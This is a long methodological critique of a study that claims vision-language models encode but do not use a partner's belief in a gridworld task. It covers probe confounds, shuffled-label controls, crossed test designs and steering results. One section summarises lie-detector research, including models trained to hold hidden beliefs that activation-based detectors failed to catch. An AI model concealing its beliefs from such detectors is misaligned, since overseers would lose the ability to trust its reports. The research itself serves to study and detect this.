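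Qwen2-VL's accuracy in the main results had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across three random splits of the data, so a two-point margin is about as wide as the variation from the choice of split. The Arm B result comes with no such measure, and both numbers in the comparison are uncertain. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study that used probes to look for test questions in a model's training data, shows that ignoring uncertainty in one of the numbers being compared can make a result look significant. One p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the analysis allowed for uncertainty in the subtracted baseline.

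Choosing the most accurate head makes small drops in accuracy even harder to detect. Qwen2-VL has 784 heads, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5 have 1,024 each, and Gemma-4 has 272. Majumdar and colleagues ranked the heads by accuracy on the held-out quarter, so chance can inflate the top head's accuracy on that quarter. Li and colleagues also ranked heads by validation accuracy, using a quarter of 148 samples.

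Suppose 100 of a model's heads have a true accuracy of 98% on the canonical pairs, and all of them fall to 95% on Arm B. If their errors were independent, the best of the 100 would probably score 100% on the 222 canonical inputs and a little over 98% on Arm B. The best score would therefore fall by less than two points, even though every head's true accuracy fell by three. Real heads share some errors, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

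Reporting only the best head's accuracy also hides changes in the other heads. On Qwen2-VL, 783 heads could drop to chance without changing the reported result. For steering, Majumdar and colleagues use 56 heads at once, which is 7% of the heads in Qwen2-VL but 21% of those in Gemma-4. The average change over those 56 would be more relevant than the change in the maximum. They could also have chosen the best head on the probe scenarios and scored it on the 222 scenarios they had set aside for testing the steering. Jiang points out that when many probes tie with perfect scores, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which one counts as the best.

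None of this makes a large drop likely. A fall to 75% or 83% would almost certainly have been noticed for Gemma-4 and InternVL2.5, so premise 2 is reasonable for these two models if "did not fall" means "did not collapse".

### What else could separate the pairs?

Premise 3 is false if it means that only belief can raise a probe's accuracy above 50%. According to the published counts, "did not see" is the matching statement in 588 of 888 cases, so a probe that responds only to the negation would still score 66% on Arm B if that arm used the belief question.

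Majumdar and colleagues could rightly reply that their best heads do far better. A head can exceed 83% accuracy only if it carries the result of comparing the statement with the scene or the caption, so their results rule out the crude shortcuts for Gemma-4 and InternVL2.5.

But the comparison need not be with what the protagonist saw. Suppose a head carries these three signals:

- $D$ is +1 if the statement agrees with the distance ("saw" with a near lever, "did not see" with a far one) and −1 otherwise.
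- $E$ is +1 if it agrees with the event ("saw" when the traveller crosses, "did not see" when it does not) and −1 otherwise.
- $W$ is +1 for "saw" and −1 for "did not see".

A probe that computes $D + E - W$ and outputs "fits" when the total is positive classifies every input correctly.

| Scene | Total for "saw" | Total for "did not see" | Matching statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever near, traveller crosses | +1 | −1 | "saw" |
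| Lever near, no crossing | −1 | +1 | "did not see" |
| Lever far, traveller crosses | −1 | +1 | "did not see" |
| Lever far, no crossing | −3 | +3 | "did not see" |

The model in this example checks the statement against a distance and, separately, against an event. It does not represent whether the protagonist saw the crossing, and it is the probe that combines the two results. Researchers use linear probes so that they can attribute a success to the model, but a linear probe can still construct a label that the model never computed. So even 100% accuracy on Arm B would not show that the head represents what the protagonist saw, let alone what the protagonist believes.

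Working out what somebody saw means combining where they stood with what happened, so a model with both comparisons has most of what it needs. That would be an interesting result about the model, but it would not justify calling the probe's direction a belief direction, because pushing the activations along that direction would change three signals at once.

If the shared caption includes the ignorance clause, the model could also compare the statement with the caption. In the counter scenarios with a near lever, the model would still need information about the event, but the caption may well report that too.

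A head might also carry a general signal for whether a statement is true. In Relay Chain, "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing" is labelled 1 exactly when it is true. Braun summarises earlier work that found truth to be linearly decodable in language models, with directions that transferred between datasets. Such a signal would score well on Arm B only if the model correctly judged whether the protagonist saw the crossing, so a good score would still be some evidence that the model understood the scene. But the direction would represent truth in general, and the same head might respond just as well to statements about the colour of the gate.

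The models' own answers complicate this explanation. When the traveller crosses out of the first lever-holder's sight, all four models say that the lever-holder saw the crossing. A head that encoded the judgment behind those answers would score about 66% on Arm B. If a high score there comes from a truth signal, that signal must differ from the model's later answers.

GridToM's statements would allow a cleaner test, which nobody appears to have published. They describe where the white agent is, so in a false-belief story the statement that matches the yellow agent's belief is false. If the test used oracle frames for both members of every first-order pair, a head that responded to truth would classify all the true-belief pairs correctly and all the false-belief pairs incorrectly, scoring 50%.

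Even if a probe decodes a belief correctly, the model may not store it as a belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave text-only language models passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small set of activation directions that held the colour Anna believed the cup to be. When they copied the activations along those directions from a passage with a different colour, the model's answer about Anna changed to the new colour. The same directions controlled answers about the real colour nearly as well, with 89 to 95% of the effect carrying over. A separate set of directions, active where the question is asked, distinguished belief from reality by selecting which of the two colours the model would report.

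A probe trained on the first set of directions could report Anna's belief accurately, although nothing in those directions marks the colour as a belief. Steele and colleagues worked with text and with interventions, so their results do not establish how a VLM handles Relay Chain. But they give a concrete case in which a probe could decode the content of a belief without finding the model's representation of belief.

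### Perfect accuracy before the crossing

Majumdar and colleagues also argue that Qwen2-VL forms its representation of belief early, because its best probe scores 100% after only a quarter of each scenario. The dataset's counts limit what the frames from that quarter could show.

A scenario lasts 16 to 32 steps, so a quarter is four to eight. A counter scenario is a rerun without the decisive event, so until then the two versions should look alike. Suppose a perfect observer sees only this opening part. When the lever is far away, the observer knows that the protagonist won't see a crossing, whatever happens later. When the lever is near, the observer has to guess, and the best guess is that the traveller will cross, which is right in 300 of 444 cases. The highest possible accuracy is

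$$\frac{444 + 300}{888} \approx 84\%$$

Fog in the false-belief pairs cannot raise this figure, because the distance is already enough to classify those pairs. To score 100%, the probe therefore needs other information about how the near-lever scenarios end, or a feature that directly marks the matching inputs. Luck is unlikely to explain the score, even with 784 heads to choose from, because the probe correctly classified all of the roughly 18 counter scenarios among the 56 held-out scenarios.

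The results for the intent question are stranger, because the average head did better than an ideal observer of the frames could. After a quarter of the scenario, accuracy on this question averaged 95.6% over all 784 heads. For lever-holders, intent has the same answers as belief, so the same limit of 84% applies. Even if the traveller's answers were perfectly predictable from the start, the limit over all three protagonists would be 89%.

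With that average, at most 69 heads could be at chance, even if every other head were perfect. That many heads would fill about two and a half of the model's 28 layers. Li and colleagues found a different pattern in LLaVA-NeXT-Video on GridToM, where the heads that separated the labels first appeared in the middle layers. A signal in almost every head, including those in the first few layers, looks more like a difference in wording than a conclusion about another agent's view. Heads in the first layer can detect that a word is present, but no earlier layer has computed what follows from it.

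The captions are the most obvious alternative explanation for the timing result. Majumdar and colleagues do not say whether they shortened the captions along with the frames. If the captions still described the whole scenario, the model could have read how it ended, and the timing result would not show when the model inferred anything from the images. The conclusion that the representation forms early assumes that the captions stop where the frames stop, or at least never mention the outcome or what the protagonist will miss.

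Belief accuracy over time is also consistent with a source outside the frames. If the model learned the outcome from the frames, accuracy should rise once the crossing comes into view, but the average over all heads stays between 69 and 70% throughout. A probe can get 66% from the wording of the statement and 75% from the clause or the fog. The average falls between these two figures, though a mixture of very good and very bad heads could also produce it.

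Scenario length could also leak information. If scenarios with and without a crossing differ in length, a quarter of each covers a different number of steps. The knowledge probe, by contrast, can legitimately score 100% from the first frame because its labels depend only on the layout. Repeating the analysis with captions that stop after the first quarter would show whether the belief probe still exceeds 84%.

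### What shuffled labels can rule out

As a further defence against confounds, Majumdar and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy fell from 91.6–100% on the true labels to 47.4–52.0%, and they conclude that the probes do not exploit "superficial structure". The method goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), but that version works differently and was designed for another problem.

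Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on had found grammatical information in a language model or had memorised which label goes with which word. They created a control task that gives each word a fixed random label. If "cat" gets the adverb label, every "cat" in the training and test sentences is labelled an adverb. The labels don't reflect grammar, but a probe can still do well by memorising them, because most words in the test set also occur in training. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

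| Probe | Real labels | Random label for each word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got much of its accuracy by memorising. The control is informative because its random labels follow a rule that a probe can learn and apply to new sentences.

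Shuffling the labels of individual examples leaves no rule for a probe to learn. The probe may memorise all the training labels, but they don't help it predict the held-out ones, so its expected accuracy on those is 50% however powerful it is. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their own control from one that assigns random labels example by example. In Majumdar and colleagues' version, selectivity is little more than ordinary accuracy minus 50 percentage points. Their control is worth running because it can catch a programming error that leaks labels from the training set into the test set, but it cannot show which kind of cue the probe uses.

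A confound passes this control because shuffling removes its correlation with the labels as thoroughly as it removes belief's. The imaginary probe that detected only "cannot" in the captions about Maxi scores 100% with the true labels. After shuffling, "cannot" is equally common under both labels, and the probe scores 50%. Its selectivity is 50 points, about the same as the highest figure in Majumdar and colleagues' comparison (50.6). If anything else in the data varies with the target property, it is not safe to infer from high selectivity that the representation encodes that property. This inference is common, and appears in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

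Shuffled labels could show how well the best head can score by luck. Researchers would shuffle the labels many times, retrain all the heads each time, and look at the spread of the highest scores. Majumdar and colleagues used only a sample of heads, and the best reached 56.0%. If 784 heads guessed independently on 222 inputs, the best would reach about 61%, so either the sample was small or the heads tended to make the same errors.

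#### Shuffling within groups

A different way of shuffling can measure a confound. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes it for medical data, such as phone recordings used to diagnose Parkinson's disease. If most of the patients in a study are men and most of the healthy participants are women, a classifier may learn to recognise men. Shuffling the diagnoses separately among the men and among the women breaks the direct link between the recordings and the disease but keeps the link through gender. The score on the shuffled data therefore shows how well a classifier can do using gender alone.

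In one simulation with a strong confound, classifiers trained on the shuffled data scored about 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained on the real diagnoses scored about 0.98, so it had learned something about the disease as well as the confound. In another simulation, the disease had no effect on the recordings, and the classifier trained on the real diagnoses scored about 0.75, similar to those trained on the shuffled data. An ordinary shuffle would have put the baseline at 0.5 in both simulations, so both classifiers would have appeared to detect the disease.

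*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies such controls to probes that use a language model's activations partway through its written reasoning to predict whether it will get a question right. The probes might be relying on how far along the reasoning is. One control, in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang, gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Braun recommends using random labels alongside the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences alone, because a probe trained to separate two sets will use anything that separates them.

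For Relay Chain's canonical pairs, one could shuffle the labels separately among inputs with and without the ignorance clause. On the assumptions used so far, 444 inputs have the clause and all are labelled 1, so shuffling doesn't change their labels. Of the other 1,332, two-thirds are labelled 0. A probe that detected only the clause would get 444 + 888 = 1,332 of the 1,776 inputs right, so the baseline would be 75% instead of 50%. Gemma-4's 94.5% would still be well above that, but selectivity would shrink from about 44 points to about 20.

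On Arm B, the same procedure gives a baseline of 66% when inputs are grouped by the wording of the statement. Grouping them by wording, distance and whether the traveller crosses leaves nothing to shuffle, because these three features together determine the label of every input. Relay Chain contains no two inputs that match on all three features but differ in what the protagonist saw, so no reshuffling or retraining on its existing scenes can separate these features from what the protagonist saw.

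## Tests that set belief against wording and view

Several designs could supply inputs that separate what the protagonist saw from the features that go with it. They differ in which feature they separate from belief and how much new material they need. Most work best without retraining the probe, because Majumdar and colleagues use the original probe's direction for steering, so that is the probe to test.

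### Clause, view and belief in all eight combinations

In the canonical false-belief pairs, the ignorance clause and the fog occur only with a matching statement. A crossed, or factorial, design uses every combination of clause, view and statement equally often, so neither the clause nor the fog predicts the label. The passages used by Trott and colleagues already have this design for text, and each names both locations twice, so counting mentions doesn't help a model answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reuses these passages. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent for a belief probe in a VLM.

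A crossed version of Relay Chain has to avoid false captions, which make Arms A and C hard to interpret. "It cannot see the gate" is false for a lever-holder next to the gate. But "It cannot see the far corner of the grid and does not know what is there" is true for every agent, because at least one corner of an 11-by-11 grid is ten or more steps away from any cell. This clause keeps the telltale words without describing the event.

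The wording of the statement also needs balancing, since "did not see" is the matching statement in two-thirds of the canonical cases. Majumdar and colleagues set aside 222 scenario bases for steering, which the probe never saw in training. The event happens in 150 of them. One could choose 300 scenes from these bases:

- 150 in which the event happens within sight
- 50 in which it happens out of sight
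- 50 in which it does not happen and the protagonist has a clear view
- 50 in which it does not happen and the protagonist has no view

The statement with "saw" then matches in 150 scenes, and the one with "did not see" matches in the other 150. Each scene appears with and without the corner clause, in fogged and full frames, and with each statement, which makes 2,400 inputs. The rest of the caption describes the layout, mentions that agents see five steps, and leaves out the event.

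The table gives the accuracy that different probes would reach on the 300 inputs in each cell. The fourth probe gives equal weight to belief and the clause, like the probe in the earlier two-cue example.

| Clause | Frames | Statement | Clause only | Fog only | Statement against frames | Belief and clause equally | What the protagonist saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | fogged | matches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
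| yes | fogged | does not match | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| yes | full | matches | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| yes | full | does not match | 0% | 100% | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| no | fogged | matches | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| no | fogged | does not match | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| no | full | matches | 0% | 0% | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| no | full | does not match | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
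| **All cells** | | | 50% | 50% | 92% | 75% | 100% |

The pattern across cells is more informative than the average. A head that only checks the statement against the frames averages 92%, but with full frames it is always wrong in the 50 scenes where the event happens out of sight. It makes no other errors. A head that compares the statement with the protagonist's distance from the event scores 83% in every cell and fails in the 50 scenes with a clear view and no event.

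This design takes 2,400 passes through the model, about a third more than the 1,776 needed to build all the canonical belief pairs once, and requires no new probes. Most of the work is changing the scripts that write captions and render frames. With 300 inputs per cell, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more because some scenes share a base.

The design has two gaps. A probe that responds to the exact phrase "cannot see the gate" would not respond to a clause about a corner. A probe that combines a distance check with an event check would still score 100% in every cell, because the design still uses Relay Chain's scenes.

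### Scoring the original probe where the cues conflict

A team that wants a quicker answer could use just two of the eight cells: the one that pairs a non-matching statement with both the clause and the fog, and the one that pairs a matching statement with neither. That leaves 600 inputs on which both surface cues point to the wrong answer.

Suppose a probe weights belief, clause and fog equally, and each separates its two values as well as the cues in the two-cue example do. When all three agree, the probe is almost always right. When the clause and the fog both conflict with belief, its accuracy falls to $\Phi(-2.1/\sqrt{3})$, or 11%. Retraining the probe would hide its dependence on the clause and the fog.

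Accuracy well below 50% is hard to explain except by the planted cues. A fall to about 50% could come from the cues or from unfamiliar combinations of caption and frames disturbing the activations. Scoring the same scenes with the cues in agreement helps to distinguish these two explanations.

A related control keeps the sentence template of a false-belief item but fills it with a true belief. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) applies this control to language models, using a method that translates intermediate activations into word probabilities. False-belief items had raised the probability of hedging words, which seemed to show lasting indecision. When the same template contained true beliefs, the probability of hedging words did not differ significantly at any layer. The apparent indecision came from the grammar of "the answer to whether … is".

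Another control took a template in which one source contradicts another and changed it so that the sources agreed. Even then, the template raised the probability of words for falsity by 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude over plain factual sentences. Conflict between the sources added only about one more order of magnitude. Each control had 20 items, which is too few to exclude a small effect of belief but enough to show that most of the original effect came from the template.

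### Same words, different agent

Swapping which agent cannot see avoids having to match two clauses. Both versions of the text contain the same words, so a model that only counts words can get no more than 50% accuracy.

Steele and colleagues used this test on language models. In one item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben". The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is blue. If the names are swapped, so that Carol sees Ben but not Anna, the right answer is red. The swap changed the model's answer to match in 99% of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B.

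They compared these derived beliefs, which the model has to work out from what Carol saw, with asserted beliefs, which the text states ("Anna believes the cup is blue"). Adding a clause about who saw what to an asserted belief left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral. The models were therefore not just reacting to any mention of seeing. In a further test on GPT-4o-mini, a repainting that the character saw overrode the earlier assertion in 91% of 80 cases. When she did not see the repainting, the model kept the asserted colour in 84%.

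Steele and colleagues also randomised who painted last, because the swap alone would not rule out a habit of naming the colour mentioned last. They treat a large difference in accuracy between the two orders as a sign of that habit. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% on the Carol items, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the orders. The 7B models did not have a large gap.

The tests also include two colours in every false-belief item. When the text mentioned only one colour, a 3B model scored 94% on questions about what one character thinks another believes, evidently by copying that colour. It scored 28% when the text mentioned two.

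In Relay Chain, one could place the red lever-holder near the gate and the blue one far away, and then swap them. The caption would read "The red lever-holder can see the gate and the blue one cannot", or the same sentence with the colours swapped, and the statement would always be about the red one. Both captions would have the same words and number of negations, and every full frame would show one agent near the gate and one far from it. This would fix the problem left by the corner clause, because "cannot" would refer to the gate in every caption. It would require new layouts, since the existing ones vary only the protagonist's position.

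A probe that passes would show that the model attributes the ignorance to the right agent, but not that it inferred the ignorance, because the caption states it. *False-Belief Tasks*, a short design note by Steele, lists this as a separate shortcut, in which a model succeeds only if the story says who saw the move. Running the swap without the sentence about who saw the move would test the inference as well.

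### Held-out wordings

For a paraphrase test, researchers train the probe with one set of wordings and score it with another. If the training captions say "cannot see" and "does not know", the test captions might say "Its view of the gate is blocked" for a distant lever-holder and "Nothing blocks its view of the gate" for a near one. The negation is now in the caption for the lever-holder that can see the gate, so a probe that learned "negation means a hidden event" would fail. Writing a few dozen templates takes little effort, but someone has to check that the new wordings don't share a cue with the old ones. Even a good paraphrase test doesn't control for the fog or the layout, and it cannot distinguish a probe for stated ignorance from a probe for belief.

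Steele and colleagues used sentences with "believes" to find the directions that select whether a model reports a character's belief or reality. The directions still worked when the sentence used "reckons" or "is convinced", although the researchers tested this on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They also tested whether the directions that carry the colour transfer between asserted and derived beliefs, which differ by much more than a verb. In the base models, directions fitted to either kind had 74 to 97% of their usual influence on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions fitted to asserted beliefs had only 47% of their usual influence on derived ones, compared with 89% the other way round. A belief probe for Relay Chain could be tested in the same way, by training it on captions that state the ignorance and scoring it on captions that give only the layout.

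One of Steele and colleagues' own probes shows why such checks matter. It predicted from the colour token whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, with 100% accuracy from layer 1 to layer 28. They report keeping related items together when splitting the data and running a control with shuffled labels. However, one colour follows "Anna believes the cup is" and the other follows "In reality the cup is", so the probe may only have detected the preceding words. Perfect accuracy from the first layer fits that explanation. Steele and colleagues make no strong claim for this probe, and use it to concede that information about belief is present at a token where they found no component that selects it in their interventions.

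Changing the plot can reveal more than changing the wording. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on second-order questions about what a container holds, but 57% to 65% on those about where an object is. On the location questions, its accuracy depended heavily on which location the text mentioned last. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on the location questions.

### What happened to truth probes

Researchers trying to build lie detectors for language models faced many of these problems earlier. They trained probes on activations to separate true statements from false ones, hoping to identify what a model represents as true.

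In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negated versions of the kind of statement the probes had been trained on. The probes generalised poorly, sometimes doing no better than chance. Whatever they had learned correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not reliably in negated ones.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, instead planted cues to test methods that look for a truth-like direction without using labels. When they added one of two arbitrary words to each film review, independently of whether the review was positive, the methods could pick up the added word instead of the sentiment. When a character named Alice gave her opinion of the review, the methods could pick up her opinion. Relay Chain's probes use labels, so they would not pick up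 a label-independent cue in this way, which is a reason to train on crossed data as well as test on it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used truth probes on models speaking as characters from other eras. It reports that the probes generalised well to other datasets but may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Role-play of this kind makes belief harder to separate from the other two, because falsehoods that people of an era believed tend to sound plausible.

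von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose views contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. With the character held constant, a probe can no longer gain accuracy by recognising the prompt. They call for training data in which truth varies independently of such companions, which is what a crossed design provides.

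In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning stayed strong, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, which Cooney attributes partly to his having selected beliefs that were readable in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

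These studies concern a model's own beliefs. A probe for a character's belief may work better because the story determines the right answer. But the early truth probes were also highly accurate on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on.

### Classifiers that never see the activations

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the caption and statement, and an image-only baseline is a classifier trained on the frames. Both use the same labels and split as the probe, and run in minutes on an ordinary computer. If either baseline matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond surface cues.

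Beating the baseline is informative only if the baseline is strong. On Relay Chain's canonical pairs, a classifier that only counts words or only detects fog would score at most 75%. If the captions report the crossing, a classifier that can combine words would reach 83%, because it can compare the statement with the caption.

#### The mirage study

VLMs sometimes confidently answer questions about an image they have not received. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, asked whether something similar happens when the image is present, and whether it can be detected from the model's activations. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the with-image reply "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the with-image reply "non-mirage-like".

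They then had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. Sometimes a slight rewording changed the label, giving matched pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. As a baseline, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the replies. The table compares it with a linear probe on the models' internal activations, for three benchmarks combined.

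| Model | Training data | Words only | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | matched pairs | 64.9% | 72.2% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | all examples | 75.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | matched pairs | 52.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | all examples | 72.8% | 59.0% |

The word-based baseline beat this probe for both models on unmatched examples, but the probe led by seven to nine points on matched pairs. The baseline still scored 64.9% for Ovis, well above chance, so it recovered a good part of the probe's signal, although Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that it could not. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions, a probe on one component of Ovis scored 63.3% against the baseline's 66.7%, though only 18 matched samples were available. This result contradicts their statement that the matched-pair probes beat the baseline for every model, benchmark and part of the network.

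A better text classifier might also narrow the margin of seven to nine points over Naive Bayes, because Naive Bayes treats each word or phrase as separate evidence. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their result as correlational.

The best probes reached up to 98% accuracy using the difference between the model's activations with and without the image. But the labels came from comparing the model's replies under the same two conditions, and a "non-mirage-like" label required the reply without the image to express uncertainty. The probes may have detected little more than that uncertainty.

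#### VisionToM

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the view confound from its probe for mental-state reasoning by keeping the video the same and varying only the answer text. The correct answer was the positive example and the wrong ones were negatives, so the probe could not use masking or layout to tell them apart. The questions came from EgoToM, a multiple-choice set about what the person wearing a camera wants, believes or will do next. Probe accuracy was highest for attention heads in the middle layers. The paper's method, VisionToM, comes from a team that overlaps with GridToM's.

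Answers can differ in wording even when the video is the same. People who write multiple-choice questions often make the correct answer longer or more specific, and Liu and colleagues report no text-only baseline for the probe. They do list models' scores without any video or description, estimated from charts in the EgoToM paper. On belief questions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 18% without context and 45% with the full video. Llama-3.1-8B, which received the context as text, scored 36% without it and 40% with it. So some models gain little from the context, but these scores don't measure what a classifier trained on the answers could learn.

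Liu and colleagues also shifted the models' activations along the directions they had found. This raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy on belief questions from 38.9% to 45.3%, while shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 20.6%. A random direction gave 39.2%. The directions therefore affect answers, but a direction for "sounds like a correct answer" would have the same effect on new questions from the same benchmark.

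The transfer result is better evidence against that explanation. Directions computed on EgoToM raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on belief questions in MMToM-QA from 47.0% to 64.3% without retraining. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the directions capture transferable reasoning about minds and not shortcuts specific to one dataset. But the intervention also includes a part meant to strengthen attention to the video, and they do not report how much of the transfer came from each part. Running the probe again without the video would show whether the answer text alone is enough to reach the same accuracy.

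### Blindfolds and barriers that look alike

Psychologists faced a version of the distance problem. An infant who expects a blindfolded woman to search in the wrong place may have learned only that people with covered eyes make mistakes, without any idea of what the woman can see.

Senju, Southgate and colleagues, in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?* (2011), used two kinds of blindfold that looked the same from outside, one opaque and the other a trick blindfold that the wearer could see through. Each infant tried on one kind, then watched an actor wearing a similar blindfold while a puppet took away an object. Infants who had worn the opaque kind looked towards the place where the actor would falsely believe the object to be, while those who had worn the trick kind did not. Both groups saw the same scene, so nothing visible in it could explain the difference.

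Kano, Krupenye and colleagues applied the same logic to apes in *Great Apes Use Self-Experience to Anticipate an Agent's Action in a False-Belief Test* (2019). The apes first encountered a barrier that was either opaque or see-through, but both kinds looked alike from a distance. They then watched an actor behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque anticipated that the actor would search in the wrong place. Other laboratories have often failed to replicate results based on young children's anticipatory looking, so the design is more secure than the findings about infants.

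The design could be adapted to Relay Chain by hanging a curtain between a nearby lever and its gate. Some curtains are striped and others dotted. A key in the caption reads either "Striped curtains are see-through and dotted curtains are solid" or the same sentence with the patterns swapped. The traveller always crosses. For a given curtain, both keys go with the same frames and use the same words, but the key determines whether the lever-holder saw the traveller cross.

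| What the probe responds to | Accuracy with curtains |
|---|---|
| Words, fog or the look of the curtain | 50% |
| Statement against frames | 50% |
| Statement against distance | 50% |
| Distance check and event check combined | 50% |
| Best sum of separate cues, including key and pattern | 75% |
| What the lever-holder saw | 100% |

Combining a distance check with an event check scores 100% on every existing Relay Chain scene, but this design catches that combination. The design needs a new object in the renderer. It also needs a model that can apply the key, so the researchers should first ask the model directly which curtains are see-through. To stay closer to the original experiments, they could replace the key with a few example frames showing the view through each curtain.

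GridToM could use glass and wooden doors in the same way, to test the content of a belief as well as sight. Separating the two would still require a scene like the one in which Maxi's mother phones him. In GridToM's version, the yellow agent would miss the move behind a wooden door and then receive a message about it.

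## What depends on the probe: the claim that models encode belief but do not use it

Majumdar and colleagues build their main claim on the probe's accuracy. They argue that VLMs represent what a partner believes and use this to answer questions about belief and knowledge, but do not use it when recommending an action. They call this a "routing failure". If the probe's direction encodes something other than belief, the claim would have to change.

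### Steering along a probe's direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, Majumdar and colleagues push the model's activations along it. For each chosen head, they take the vector $z$ that the head outputs at the last token and change it as follows:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\,u$$

Here $u$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, pointing from non-matching statements towards matching ones. The number $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $u$, so $\alpha$ counts standard deviations. They set $\alpha$ to +10 or −10 and steer 56 heads at once. This steering is strong, since the two settings differ by 20 standard deviations, whereas the two classes in the earlier two-cue example were 4.2 apart.

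If steering along the belief direction changes the model's answers about belief, the direction affects those answers. The new step in *CARD* is to steer along the direction for one question while asking another, such as whether the lever-holder should release its lever.

Even with a perfect probe, it is unclear how steering along the belief direction should change the recommended action. The direction represents "this statement is correct", and in Relay Chain the correct statement is more often "did not see" than "saw". During steering, the model gets only a question, with no statement to judge. A direction from "out of sight" to "within sight" would give a clearer prediction, because a lever-holder who saw the crossing should let go.

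### The recommended action hardly moves

The table shows how often the answer differed between $\alpha=-10$ and $\alpha=+10$ in 144 cases with the first lever-holder as protagonist. The last column is for steering along the intent direction, which comes from a probe trained on statements about the action itself.

| Model | Belief answers, belief direction | Knowledge answers, belief direction | Recommended action, belief direction | Recommended action, intent direction |
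|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.3% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | 33.3% | 29.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 31.9% | 29.9% | 5.6% | 0% |

The largest effect on the action was 15.3%, for InternVL2.5 steered along the knowledge direction. The few changes do not cancel out in the accuracy figures, although Majumdar and colleagues describe them as balanced. As $\alpha$ rose from −10 to +10, all seven of Gemma-4's changed answers went from wrong to right, and all eight of InternVL2.5's from right to wrong. With the knowledge direction, 21 of InternVL2.5's 22 changes went from wrong to right.

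Across all three protagonists, steering also did not raise accuracy on the action question in 95 of 108 measurements, and the largest gain was 12 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues call the null result statistically tight, but their 95% upper bound on the improvement is 18.7 points, not far below the 22.9 points for the belief question.

They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has about four times as many parameters. Its recommendations for the first lever-holder were the same under every push, with an accuracy of 30.6% for near levers and 100% for far ones. A model that always answered "don't release" would get exactly these scores. They cite a change from 96.7% to 98.7% on a belief question as evidence that steering did affect other answers, but this change is too small to make the comparison convincing. They make no claim about larger models.

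The last column of the table is the most damaging to Majumdar and colleagues' interpretation. If pushing along the intent direction cannot change the recommended action either, the experiment does not show that belief in particular fails to affect the action. They argue that the null result is informative because the belief and intent directions overlap (cosines of 0.28 to 0.57), so pushing along one partly pushes along the other. But that overlap matters only if pushing along the intent direction can change the action.

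### What the four accuracies reveal

Counter scenarios, in which the decisive event never happens, help to identify how a model answers without any steering. For a lever-holder, the right answer to both the belief and the action question is "yes" only when the traveller crosses within sight. Different ways of answering therefore produce different accuracies in the four situations:

| The model answers "yes" | Near lever, crossing | Far lever, crossing | Near lever, no crossing | Far lever, no crossing |
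|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| whenever the traveller crosses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| whenever the lever is near | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
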